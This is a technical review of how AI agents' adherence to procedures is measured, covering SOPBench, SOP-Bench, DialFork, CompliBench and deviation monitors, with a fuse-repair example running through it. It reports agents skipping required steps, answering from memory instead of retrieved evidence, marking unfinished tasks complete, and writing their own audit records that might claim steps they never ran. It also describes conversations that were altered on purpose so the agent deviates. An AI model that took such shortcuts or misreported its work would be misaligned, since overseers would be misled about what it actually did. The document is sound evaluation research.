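The rule weights add up to 14.5. Answer A breaks rules with a total weight of 10, so it scores 1 − 10/14.5 = 0.31. Answer B breaks rules with a total weight of 9.5, so it scores 0.34.

These scores depend heavily on how many rules the scorer writes, so they are comparable only under the same set of rules. The weights apply to each rule, and a real task usually has several rules in some layers. If the scorer writes an order rule for each of the four neighbouring pairs and a count rule for each of the five calls, the total weight rises to 35.5. Answer A then scores 0.46 and Answer B scores 0.73, even though the robot in Answer B reached into a live circuit and fitted the wrong fuse. The robot's actions have not changed, but Answer B satisfies most of the new rules.

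The framework gives exact inputs a low weight because, in its accompanying benchmark, one early arithmetic error changes the inputs of many later calls, and a heavier weight would reduce the score to almost nothing. An error in a fuse rating doesn't spread this way, so a repair team would want a higher weight.

The benchmark has 12 types of task, each with a prescribed procedure that takes 2 to 50 tool calls. In one, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends even ones to one tool and odd ones to another, and adds up the results. The tools have names such as "tool_a" and perform simple arithmetic, so general knowledge doesn't help. Seven models each completed 360 runs with no enforcement of the rules.

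| Model | Full-sequence checks passed | Pair-order checks passed | Compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 76.2% | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 80.5% | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.0% | 60.3% | 0.831 | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29.2% | 48.9% | 0.789 | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 31.2% | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1% | 14.4% | 0.617 | 32.5% |
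| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.9% | 24.9% | 0.596 | 55.6% |

Every model scored lowest on the full-sequence layer. All models except Gemma 4 26B and DeepSeek V4 Flash passed at least 86% of the checks in each of the four layers not shown. The models mostly chose the right tools and inputs but used the tools in a different order from the reference.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the full-sequence checks. The paper attributes this gap to models taking shortcuts when a procedure becomes long, either by sending calls in batches or by skipping them. Some of the failures are probably harmless, but the pass rates don't show how many. The rules for each task come from one recorded correct run, so an agent that processes independent items in a different order also fails, and a single misplaced call among fifty is enough to fail the full-sequence check.

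The same language can test whether an agent looked up its answer. A second experiment required every identifier, file path and number in the final answer to appear in a tool result. It used 1,917 traces of agents answering questions about 16 Python repositories. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers met this requirement. Across the models, accuracy fell from 52.0% on the most popular repositories to 24.0% on the least popular. This is consistent with answering from memory, although the repositories also differ in size and complexity.

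When told to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the models passed more often, but for the two larger models most of the additional passes were refusals. A refusal passes the rule because it contains nothing to check, so a scorer using the rule should count refusals separately. A model judge that also read the traces agreed with the rule on 77.6% of them, but kappa was only 0.09, barely above chance.

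Compliance can also serve as a training reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on simplified tasks, with half the reward based on compliance and the rest split between answer correctness and closeness to the reference trace. On the full benchmark, its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. Its average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so the improvement didn't come from making more calls.

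### When an omission becomes certain

The rule "¬inspect W lock" breaks the moment the robot inspects the fuse with the power on, and no later call can repair it. Now take the rule that every lock must eventually lead to an unlock:

G(lock → F unlock)

The robot can't have broken this rule while it is still working, because its next call might be the unlock. *AgentLTL* therefore checks rules of the first kind before each call and rules of the second kind only when the trace ends.

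A scorer can often bring the verdict forward. One option is a deadline, such as requiring the unlock within three calls of the new fuse. Another is to tie the missing step to a later event, as the restart rule does by detecting a missing unlock when the robot tries to restart. The final message can be that event too:

¬report W unlock

Under this rule, the agent may not report that a repair is finished until it has unlocked the power. Software that enforces the rule can stop a false completion report before the user reads it.

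Enforcing the rules in software has had mixed results. In the benchmark's milder setting, the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, most for DeepSeek V4 Flash (from 0.596 to 0.867), and fell slightly for the two that had scored highest. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It was the worst of the three settings for four models, because they had no chance to recover. Neither setting suits the lock-off, since the milder one would let a robot touch the live fuse if it repeated the call, and the stricter one could end the run with the pump half repaired. It would be safer to block the call every time and pass the job to a technician.

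### Benchmarks of standard operating procedures

Two benchmarks with almost the same name test agents on standard operating procedures. One of them, SOPBench, first appeared in March 2025 as *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with 663 tasks in banking, healthcare, driver licensing, libraries and online retail. In one task, the agent may book a driving test for a user only if the user is old enough, is eligible for the test and has chosen a valid time. The researchers vary which conditions hold, so the agent should sometimes refuse.

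The agent reads the conditions in its prompt, and a separate program contains the same conditions as code. A run passes only if it meets three requirements:

1. The agent takes no action whose conditions fail.
2. The final database matches the one that the program produces.
3. Every action comes after the checks it requires, according to a graph of dependencies.

If an agent books the test without checking the user's age, and the user happens to be old enough, the run meets the first two requirements but fails the third. The graph allows alternatives, such as confirming identity by either a password or a social security number, so runs don't all have to follow the same sequence.

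GPT-4o passed 69.1% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.2% and Llama 3.1 70B 31.1%. OpenAI's o1 ran only the healthcare tasks because of its cost, and passed 91.5% of them, compared with 73.9% for GPT-4o. These models are now old. The revised version, *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has 167 tools, seven domains and more than 900 tests.

Yu, Yin and colleagues reran SOPBench with six models in *Compile, Then Page* (July 2026), converting its procedures into pseudo-code, structured text that resembles a program. The conversion never lowered scores significantly, and it raised them by up to 16.0 points where the benchmark's original prose had worked badly. A low score can therefore result from unclearly written procedures as well as from an agent ignoring instructions.

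The other benchmark, SOP-Bench, comes from Amazon. In its first version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), two agent designs had average success rates of 27% and 48% on 1,811 tasks. The current version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks, including patient intake, dangerous goods and aircraft inspection. Claude 4 Opus had the highest average success rate of the 11 models tested, at 72.4%. The best result for each procedure ranged from 100% on patient intake to 58% on "Know Your Business", which involves verifying a company's details. On a video annotation procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 37% of tasks with only the six tools it needed, and in 20.8% when the researchers added 20 others.

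Unlike SOPBench, SOP-Bench scores the final output against an answer key and doesn't score the steps. It also reports a completion rate, the share of tasks the agent itself marks complete. With the agent design that had the higher average, Claude 4 Opus marked every Know Your Business task complete, but only 31% of its answers were right, so the mark is weak evidence of a correct answer. The model may have carried out every check before giving some of the wrong answers, so those completion reports weren't necessarily false.

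Scoring only the output can reward an agent for ignoring the procedure. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) found a faulty tool in SOP-Bench's warehouse inspection tasks. The tool decides whether a barcode matches by testing whether the order number is even, and its result contradicts the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that relied on the tool could score at most 58.7%. Given the whole procedure at once, DeepSeek V3.2 read the barcode field directly from the task data and scored 57%. When made to follow the steps one at a time, it used the tool and scored 45%.

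### Success backed by the required steps

Schabert and Peters set out to measure how often agents succeed on SOP-Bench without following the procedure. They ran four models on 13 of its procedures, for a total of 15,475 trials. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the model to report that it had finished that step.

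Raw success is the share of trials with a correct answer. Grounded success counts a correct answer only if the agent also called at least half of the expected tools:

coverage = expected tools that the agent called ÷ all expected tools

The table covers 12 of the procedures and omits one because it had too many branches for the threshold to work. The last column gives the correct answers on Know Your Business that fell below the threshold when the model had the whole procedure.

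| Model | Raw success, whole procedure | Grounded success, whole procedure | Grounded success, one step at a time | Ungrounded correct answers, Know Your Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 65.5% | 61.0% | 67.5% | 22 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.7% | 78.6% | 79.0% | 36 of 73 |
| GLM 5 | 86.9% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 20 of 65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.8% | 85.5% | 83.8% | 34 of 71 |

The gap between raw and grounded success averages only 2 to 4.5 points, but on Know Your Business between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded. These are answers for which the agent called fewer than half the expected tools, although the paper describes them as reached without a single prescribed check.

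Releasing one step at a time reduced ungrounded answers to 0.2–0.3% of trials. It also made some models less accurate. DeepSeek V3.2's correct answers on Know Your Business fell from 73 to 35 out of 90. Apparently a model can often guess the outcome of these tasks from the case data, and guessing worked better than following the procedure. That may be a fault in the benchmark, but a company that must prove it verified its customers can't use guesses.

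Clearer instructions can also lead a model to skip tool calls. When the researchers rewrote the procedures to include explicit requirements, exact tool names and decision thresholds, DeepSeek V3.2's raw success rate rose from 60.8% to 82.6%. The share of its correct answers that were ungrounded also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the thresholds let it infer an answer without calling the tools.

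The threshold of one half is lenient. The robot that carries out Answer A calls three of the five expected tools, so its coverage is 60% and its repair counts as grounded even though it never locked the power off. Answer B has full coverage because the measure ignores the order of calls, their inputs and any extra calls. For two branching procedures, the researchers also had to estimate the expected tools from those that most of the correct runs had used. If most of those runs skipped a check, the expected set leaves it out.

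Schabert and Peters chose the threshold to avoid penalizing agents that correctly take a short branch. Thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar results, but requiring every expected tool reversed one finding. GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 then followed the procedure less often with single steps than with the whole procedure (84% against 87% for GLM 5, and 83% against 89% for Kimi K2.5). The benchmark doesn't list the tools each task requires, so it is unclear which standard is more accurate. A team with its own manual can avoid this problem by listing the active steps for each test case.

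The paper presents the record that the model writes after each step as an audit trail. Because the model writes this record itself, and the server advances when the model reports that it has finished, the record could include a step the model never ran. The coverage figures don't have this weakness because they come from the log of tool calls, which an auditor should compare with the model's record.

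### An audit of industrial workflows

Badave and colleagues studied failures in 225 traces from simulated industrial maintenance, where several agents share jobs such as retrieving sensor data, forecasting and writing work orders. Six models produced the traces in response to 42 questions. A model judge labelled every trace, then a human reviewer spent 8 to 12 minutes on each and assigned it one or more of five categories.

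| Category | Meaning | Times found by reviewers | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The agent skips, reorders or invents a required step, or claims a step it never took. | 95 | 0.784 |
| Factual | The agent contradicts the data. | 65 | 0.719 |
| Scope | An agent acts outside its assigned role. | 49 | 0.719 |
| Logical | The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. | 21 | 0.258 |
| Referential | The agent refers to an earlier result or item that doesn't exist. | 17 | 0.222 |

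Procedural errors were the most common category, making up 38.5% of the 247 labels and appearing in 42% of the traces. Nearly half of the faulty traces had errors in more than one category. The chiller run, for instance, had both a procedural and a factual error.

The judge found 78 of the 95 traces with procedural errors and wrongly flagged 26 (20%) of the 130 without them. Judges did much worse on the omissions and swaps that Singh and colleagues planted. The judge here had the expected answer, and its prompt counted stopping early and claiming success too soon as procedural errors, both of which are easier to notice than two swapped steps. It didn't have the prescribed workflow, although the paper calls procedural errors invisible without one.

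Each human reviewer's file included the judge's verdict, with instructions to ignore it at first, although the paper calls the review blind. This may have somewhat inflated the agreement between reviewer and judge. The judge's prompt also defined a scope error differently, as answering a different question or changing the target of the task, so the judge and the reviewers may have been labelling different things in that category.

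Reviewers placed 47.5% of procedural errors in the agents' actions and most of the rest in their final responses or written reasoning. A monitor that checks only tool calls would miss many of these errors, including false claims of completion.

Badave and colleagues trained three classifiers on the traces, but the best reached an AUC of only 0.689. A single yes-or-no mark for whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified reached 0.908. The researchers suggest using such marks to stop an agent during a run, but their system assigned them only after each run had ended. A mark for whether the agents had worked in the correct sequence was a weaker guide, because 43.7% of the traces that received it still contained some kind of hallucination.

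## Finding where a conversation leaves its procedure

A trace exists only when an agent works through software. When an assistant talks someone through a repair, the person does the work, and the only record may be a transcript. There may also be no written procedure, since a company can record calls for years without writing down what its best agents do.

In a conversation, the procedure takes several turns, and what the user says along the way determines which steps apply. A scorer therefore has to work out the applicable steps again after every message. Identifying the first turn that went wrong also lets a reviewer start reading there and lets a live monitor interrupt before the user acts on the mistake.

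### What the evaluator has to work with

Some systems keep a running record of what the user has said, such as the destination and date of a trip. Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026) use this record in *SAGE*, a different tool from the customer-service benchmark of the same name. It compares the record before and after each turn and asks four questions:

- Did the system store the value that the user gave?
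- Does the workflow allow the agent's question at this point?
- Did the agent confirm only after the required details were in place?
- Does the conversation support every stored value?

If a user asks for Oxford and the agent politely confirms Cambridge, the last check fails however well the reply reads.

Program rules and small classifiers settle 81–91% of these questions, and the tool can leave the rest unanswered. On four sets of 223–280 turns, its F1 was 0.86–0.93, compared with 0.79–0.92 for the best GPT-4.1 judge. Giving the judges the same record lowered their F1 by up to 0.09. The test somewhat favours the tool because the researchers planted the same four kinds of failure that it is designed to detect.

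Without such a record, an evaluator can try to reconstruct the procedure from transcripts. *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (2025) describes typical errors models make in this task. If a workflow let the agent ask for either a full name or an account ID, models usually kept only one of the two. If any one of several conditions was enough to proceed, such as a recent purchase or an original receipt, models tended to require them all in sequence. A scorer using such a reconstruction would penalize agents for taking a permitted alternative.

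An evaluator can also compare a conversation with others known to be sound, without using a written procedure. Burdisso and colleagues built DialFork (October 2026) mainly to test such methods.

### How DialFork makes a conversation go wrong

DialFork needs conversations in which the exact turn that departs from the procedure is known. It starts from STAR, a collection of role-played service conversations covering 24 tasks in 12 domains, such as booking a hotel or reporting bank fraud. STAR includes a flowchart for each task and the instructions given to the people playing the two roles. Burdisso and colleagues used these instructions to have two copies of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, play the agent and the user. Filtering left 2,134 conversations that followed the flowcharts.

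They then replayed each conversation with the same random seed, which makes the model repeat its earlier choices apart from minor rewordings. Just before a chosen turn, they added an instruction telling the agent to misbehave in a particular way from then on. They call this point the fork. Each conversation has four evenly spaced forks:

fork turn = 1 + round((k − 1) × T ÷ 4), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

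where T is the number of agent turns. With eight agent turns, the forks come at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. An early fork leaves little of the original conversation intact, and a late one leaves most of it.

Each of the four kinds of misbehaviour corrupts a different part of the workflow: its states and actions, the rule for choosing the next step, or the objective. The pump examples below are not from DialFork.

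| Kind of deviation | What the agent does after the fork | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong workflow | It follows the procedure for another task. | It takes the user through ordering a new pump. |
| Wrong choice of step | It skips, repeats, reverses, loops or randomizes steps. | It tells the user to restart the pump before anything else. |
| Wrong goal | It pursues a different objective, such as collecting feedback. | It asks how satisfied the user is with the pump. |
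| Conflicting goal | It keeps the procedure but adds a competing rule, such as confirming every detail. | It asks the user to confirm each answer twice. |

Four kinds at four positions give 16 altered versions of each conversation, and 36,278 conversations in all, including the originals.

The last kind may not be a procedural failure. Confirming an answer twice is tiresome, but few manuals forbid it, and the user may still complete every step in order.

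The agent was also told to deviate. Its initial prompt included a warning that this might happen, and the later instruction called for an "unhappy path". If a model omits the lock-off by accident, the omission may be much less obvious.

### What the annotators confirmed

Thirty volunteers judged 428 of the conversations, from five tasks, with the task's steps shown alongside. For each conversation, they first rated from 0 to 100 how well the agent followed the steps, before learning anything about how it was made. Without conflicting goals, ratings averaged 14 for the earliest fork, 19, 41 and 58 for the later ones, and 94 for unaltered conversations. For conflicting goals, the average rose only from 59 at the first fork to 70 at the last, which fits the doubt about whether these goals break the procedure.

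The annotators then read a description of a misbehaviour and said whether it had occurred. They confirmed the true description in 91% of altered conversations, but they also confirmed a false description in 45% of altered conversations and 8% of unaltered ones. People evidently noticed that something was wrong more reliably than they identified what it was.

When annotators confirmed the misbehaviour, they marked the turn where it began. They chose the exact fork turn in 67% of cases and came within one agent turn of it in 77%. Almost all the errors were late, and many may not be errors. If the agent switches from booking a hotel room to searching for one, and both procedures begin by asking the user's name, its first turn after the fork still looks correct. A detector that flags the first visibly wrong turn would then be scored as late, even though no earlier turn looked wrong.

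Finally, the annotators judged that the agent had followed or mostly followed the workflow before the fork in 95% of cases. To extend these checks beyond five tasks, Burdisso and colleagues compared 13 model judges with the annotators and ran one, based on Qwen3.6-35B, on the whole collection. That judge confirmed the true misbehaviour in 84% of altered conversations and wrongly confirmed one in 2% of unaltered conversations.

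### Comparing sets of conversations

A company that replaces its support assistant may want to know whether the new one handles calls the way the old one did. FlowKL, one of two measures that Burdisso and colleagues introduce, tests this in three stages.

1. A program converts every turn in a set of sound conversations into an embedding and groups similar turns into clusters. Each cluster stands for a step, such as asking about the fuse. Counting how often one cluster follows another gives a probability for each transition.
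2. Each conversation gets a score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its transitions.
3. The program smooths the scores of the sound set into a distribution, does the same for the new set, and measures the difference between the two.

The formulas for the last two stages are

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

FlowKL = ∫ s(x) log [s(x) ÷ t(x)] dx

where s and t are the distributions of scores in the sound set and the new set. The second formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

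Suppose a pump conversation has three transitions with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Its score is 0.87. If the agent replaces the middle transition with a jump that has a probability of 0.05, the score falls to 0.34. But the score is defined to include only transitions that occur in the sound conversations, so a jump that no sound agent made can't lower it.

To test FlowKL, the researchers grouped the altered conversations by fork position and checked whether it ranked the groups in order, with the earliest fork furthest from the originals and the latest fork closest. They compared it with two distances from 2021, Fréchet BERT Distance and Precision–Recall Distance, which directly compare the embeddings of neighbouring turns.

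| Distance | Average Kendall's tau | Tau for wrong choice of step | All four sets in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet BERT Distance | 0.913 | 0.792 | 77.1% |
| Precision–Recall Distance | 0.878 | 0.764 | 68.8% |
| FlowKL | 0.882 | 0.903 | 67.7% |

A random ordering of the four sets would be correct 4.2% of the time. The overall differences between the three distances are not statistically significant. FlowKL did best on wrong choices of step, the kind of error most similar to a skipped lock-off. A person can also inspect its graph to see the expected transitions.

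The test is easier than the company's problem, because every conversation in each altered set deviates. If a new assistant mishandled one call in fifty, the two distributions might barely differ. The graph also shows what the company's old agents usually did, which may differ from what the manual requires. If those agents never mentioned locking the power off, a new agent that did would appear to deviate.

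### Comparing two conversations

To find past calls that unfolded like a given one, a reviewer needs a distance between two individual conversations. FlowScore computes it by pairing turns. Let S(i, j) be the similarity between turn i of the first conversation, which has n turns, and turn j of the second, which has m. Then

P = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ S(i, j)

R = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ S(i, j)

FlowScore = 1 − 2PR ÷ (P + R)

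The formula matches each turn to its closest counterpart in the other conversation, takes an average in each direction, and combines the two averages as F1 combines precision and recall. A score of 0 means a perfect match.

The table below compares a sound conversation with three agent turns (rows) to another that omits the lock-off and ends with a survey (columns). The similarities are invented, and the table leaves out the user's turns for brevity.

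| | Inspect the fuse | Fit a 10 A fuse | Rate our service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lock the power off** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Inspect the fuse** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Fit a 10 A fuse** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0, so P is 0.80. The highest values in the columns are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2, so R is 0.73. FlowScore is therefore 1 − 0.77 = 0.23.

Suppose the second conversation contains all three correct turns but puts the lock-off last. Every turn still has a perfect match, so FlowScore is 0, even though the user has handled a live fuse. FlowScore as tested ignores turn order because the program embeds each turn separately. Burdisso and colleagues intend it for embeddings that reflect the surrounding turns, but they know of no public model that produces these for dialogue turns.

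In the test for pairs, a method ranks four altered versions of a conversation by their distance from the original. With seven different embedding models, FlowScore's average tau was 0.81–0.85. A method would average 0.83 if it ranked the versions perfectly half the time and swapped one pair of neighbours the other half. Embedding each whole conversation as a single list of numbers gave only 0.52–0.75. Such an embedding mostly reflects the topic, which stays the same when the agent skips a step. Comparing the conversations turn by turn shows which turns have no counterpart.

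Two findings make FlowScore's lead less impressive. The altered versions repeat the original's opening almost word for word, and simply counting identical opening turns gave a tau of 0.68. FlowScore does better than that, but it must also benefit from the copying, since every copied turn has a near-perfect match. Two real calls would seldom share so much wording.

When the researchers pooled all the conversations judged in the human study, FlowScore's correlation with the deviation people perceived was 0.58, the lowest of the embedding-based methods. Averaging each conversation's turn embeddings and comparing the averages gave 0.67. Burdisso and colleagues caution that this pooled comparison mixes tasks and kinds of deviation, so it doesn't rank the methods on their original task. But the result leaves open whether FlowScore would suit a team that wants distances to match its reviewers' judgement.

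FlowDTW, which aligns the two conversations in order, scored lower than FlowScore with every embedding model (0.72–0.74), even on wrong choices of step. Aligning conversations in order is therefore not enough by itself.

### Detecting the first wrong turn

A live monitor has to decide after each turn whether the conversation has left its procedure, without seeing the rest of it. The improbable-transition detector does this with the same clusters as FlowKL. It learns from sound conversations how likely each step is, given the two turns before it, and raises an alarm at the first turn whose probability falls below a threshold.

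Checking every turn makes a false alarm more likely over a whole conversation. If each check has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out for records of tool calls. A rate of 1% per turn becomes 14% over 15 turns. The DialFork detector's threshold is therefore based on the least probable transition in each sound conversation, and is set so that only about 5% of those conversations would trigger an alarm.

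Burdisso and colleagues trained the detector on 1,061 correct conversations and tested it on 1,073 others and their altered versions. They also asked five open models of at most 70 billion parameters to read each finished conversation and name the first wrong turn. Each model did this once with only the transcript and once with the task's workflow as well. The table shows results for the detector and three of the models. The average error is measured in turns, counting those of both speakers.

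| Method | Average error in turns | Altered conversations flagged | Sound conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable transition | 1.98 | 93.9% | 12.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, transcript only | 5.23 | 78.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, transcript only | 4.50 | 80.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, transcript only | 5.85 | 73.3% | 9.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, with workflow | 2.57 | 92.9% | 16.7% |
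| Llama 3.3 70B, with workflow | 1.83 | 93.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with workflow | 2.10 | 93.0% | 30.5% |

Without the workflow, Gemma 4 located the fork no better than always naming the first turn, which gives an average error of 5.64. With the workflow, its error fell to about the detector's level, but it flagged three times as many sound conversations. The two models not shown flagged even more of the sound conversations with the workflow, 54% and 82%.

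The comparison favored the detector, so it doesn't show that counting transitions works better than reading. The detector was trained on hundreds of sound conversations on the same tasks by the same generator, which in effect gave it the workflow in another form. The models were given no examples, and their prompt asked for an answer without written reasoning. Larger current models might do much better with examples and room to reason.

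The best methods still misplace the start of the deviation by about two turns and wrongly flag 12–30% of conversations that follow the procedure. Two turns is about one message from the agent, since the count includes the user's turns. Much of the error comes from deviations caused by conflicting goals, where the detector was off by 4.13 turns on average, compared with 0.93–1.63 for the other three kinds. These deviations can start late because a conflicting goal, such as an instruction to confirm every detail, has no visible effect until there is a detail to confirm.

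The false alarms are a bigger problem, especially in live use if real deviations are rare. The threshold was meant to flag about 5% of sound conversations, but it flagged 12.5% of new ones. With other embedding models, the rate ranged from 4% to 44%, so a team would have to measure it on its own calls.

The detector can also miss departures from the procedure when a repair branches. It considers only the two preceding turns, so it may overlook a conflict with something the user said earlier. Its clusters group turns by their role in the conversation, so "the fuse is blown" and "the fuse looks fine" could end up in the same cluster. Tightening the cable would then seem a normal next step after either report. Some troubleshooting datasets provide the flowchart, and a method that uses it can distinguish the two reports.

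DialFork's design probably makes detection easier than it would be in practice. One model wrote both sides of every conversation, and each altered conversation contains one deviation that continues to the end. A real assistant might skip the lock-off and then give every remaining step correctly. DialFork's simulated users also know what they want and object when the agent deviates. Someone who has never repaired a pump wouldn't notice a missing lock-off, so the conversation would contain no complaint to reveal the omission.

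### Judging every turn against the rules

A company with written rules can ask a judge to check each turn against them. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 318 simulated calls about airlines, healthcare and insurance. The calls averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations, so they are closer than DialFork to a call in which an agent errs, recovers and errs again.

The researchers rewrote about 30% of the workflow rules in the simulated agent's rulebook and gave the judge the original version. To make the test hard, they favoured rewritten rules whose violations another model judge had missed. For every turn, the judge had to name the rule that applied and say whether the agent had broken it. The ranges below cover the three industries.

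| Judge | Compliant turns right | Violations detected | Whole conversations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column is strict, because one mistake anywhere fails the conversation. A judge that was right on 96% of turns would get every turn right in only about half of 17-turn conversations, if its mistakes were independent. Some of the mistakes that count are harmless. In one insurance call, GPT-5 correctly found no violation in a polite goodbye, but it was marked wrong because it matched the goodbye to the rule on transferring callers instead of the rule on ending calls.

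Training on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5 greatly improved the small Qwen model, including on the other two industries. However, the same pipeline generated the training and test calls, so the model could do worse on real calls.

Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes and found it too strict on compliant turns and too lenient on violations. For instance, it demanded exact wording that no rule required, but accepted an agent that kept talking when it should have transferred the caller to a person. The most common mistake was matching a turn to the wrong rule, which accounted for 70% of its missed violations. In these cases, the agent's wrong behaviour resembled a legitimate step from elsewhere in the workflow. With the pump, a judge might likewise accept tightening the cable without checking the state of the fuse. Requiring the judge to write down the current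 branch before giving its verdict might prevent this.

### First deviation, breakdown and cause of failure

Other research looks for the turn where a conversation or task went wrong, but often defines "wrong" differently. In a long-running competition on dialogue breakdown, annotators mark the turns after which a conversation is hard to continue. *ChatChecker* (2025) tests a detector on the competition's data. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) proposes using a small model to monitor live conversations for breakdowns and call a larger model when needed. Answer A would cause no breakdown, since "inspect the fuse" is easy to respond to whether or not the power is off.

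*TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether a booking conversation will fail. Its model tracks stored details, such as a hotel's price range, and checks them for signs of trouble, such as values that keep changing. At the chosen threshold, the model detected 54% of failing conversations and wrongly flagged 14% of successful ones. Its AUC was 0.741 with correct records of the stored details, but 0.617 when a model had to generate those records from the conversation. A supervisor can use such a forecast to decide which call to join, but the forecast doesn't identify a broken step, and a call can succeed even when a step is broken.

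Research on software agents looks for the "decisive error" in a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defined the task for groups of agents as finding the agent responsible and the earliest decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its judge to choose an error without which the run could have succeeded, and to choose the earlier step if later ones only repeat or spread its mistake. *RecordRoute* (2026) also asks for the type of error, and accepts more than one step as correct where the location is ambiguous.

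These rules are useful for conversations because one deviation often leads to others. An evaluator can also use them to report Answer A's missing unlock as a consequence of its missing lock-off, which shows which turn needs fixing.

The first deviation and the decisive error can be different turns. An agent may harmlessly skip a greeting at turn 1, then take the wrong branch at turn 6 and ruin the repair. A successful run has no decisive error, so methods that look for one would never examine a call in which the user fixed the pump with the power on. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) tested its method on 184 runs, all of them failures. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) doesn't need people to label individual steps, but it also learns from failed runs.

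Changing a suspected turn and replaying the rest of the conversation can test whether that turn caused the failure. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) does this for ordinary conversations by replacing one of the assistant's replies and then sending the user's original later messages. Reusing those messages works less well in a repair conversation, where they depend on what the assistant asked. If the new reply asks about the fuse and the user's recorded message answers a question about the cable, the rest of the replay is no longer a plausible conversation.

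## Testing a measure and setting its alarm threshold

Every measure described so far is sometimes wrong. A team that wants to use one on its own repair calls needs to know how often it misses failures, how often it flags sound outputs, and whether those rates will hold for real calls. The team can learn most of this from six tests. The cheap tests come first because a measure that fails them isn't worth paying people to check.

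1. Plant known errors in correct outputs and check that the right score moves.
2. Run the measure on correct outputs and count the false alarms.
3. Check that length or some other shortcut doesn't explain the results.
4. Compare the verdicts with those of trained people, separately for each class of output.
5. If the measure uses a model judge, choose one from outside the family of the tested models.
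6. Repeat the tests on errors that nobody planted.

### Planted errors and clean controls

Each planted error should come with a prediction of which scores it will change. In the correct five-step answer for the pump with a blown fuse, deleting the lock-off step should lower step recall from 5/5 to 4/5 and the order score from 4/4 to 3/4, and leave precision at 1. Changing 10 A to 13 A should affect only the quantity check. Singh and colleagues planted failures in this way and showed that each one changed the intended score.

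Some of the planted errors should look plausible. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested several checks on a simulated collection of scientific records in which every error was known. A check for values outside the plausible range raised no false alarms but caught only 38% of the unit errors, because the rest still gave believable numbers. A similar check on the pump would catch a 1,000 A fuse but miss a 13 A one.

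A clean control is an output with nothing wrong in it. The controls should include answers that differ harmlessly from the reference, such as one that fetches the spare fuse early. Many controls are needed because a measure that flags none of n clean outputs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 30 outputs, that upper limit is about 10%.

A threshold needs to be tested on controls that the team didn't use to set it, because the false-alarm rate can be much higher on new outputs, as Burdisso and colleagues found with DialFork.

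### Length as a shortcut

Faulty outputs often differ from sound ones in length, so a measure can score well by tracking length alone. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found that response length predicted whether a response contained a hallucination with an AUC of 0.782. Length is a real warning sign because longer responses contain more claims, any of which could be wrong. But it doesn't show which claim is wrong, and it doesn't help detect a short answer that omits a required step such as the lock-off.

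The labels used in a test can also depend on length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examined hallucination detectors that researchers usually test against ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Padding an answer with repetition changes its ROUGE score without changing its facts. Replacing ROUGE with a model judge that agreed much better with human judgments lowered one detector's AUC on answers from Mistral 7B from 0.852 to 0.584. Simple rules based on answer length matched or beat some elaborate detectors.

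Comparing only outputs of similar length removes most of this effect. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted its examples into four length bands, and its detector's AUC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each. The AUC fell to 0.865 on the longest tenth of the examples, though there were only 31 of these.

Length could also have helped the DialFork detector, since the altered conversations average 21.2 turns and the originals 15.5. The detector flagged 12.5% of sound conversations. If its alarm rate per turn were the same in the altered ones, the extra turns would raise that share to about 17%. It flagged 94% of them, so length explains little of its success.

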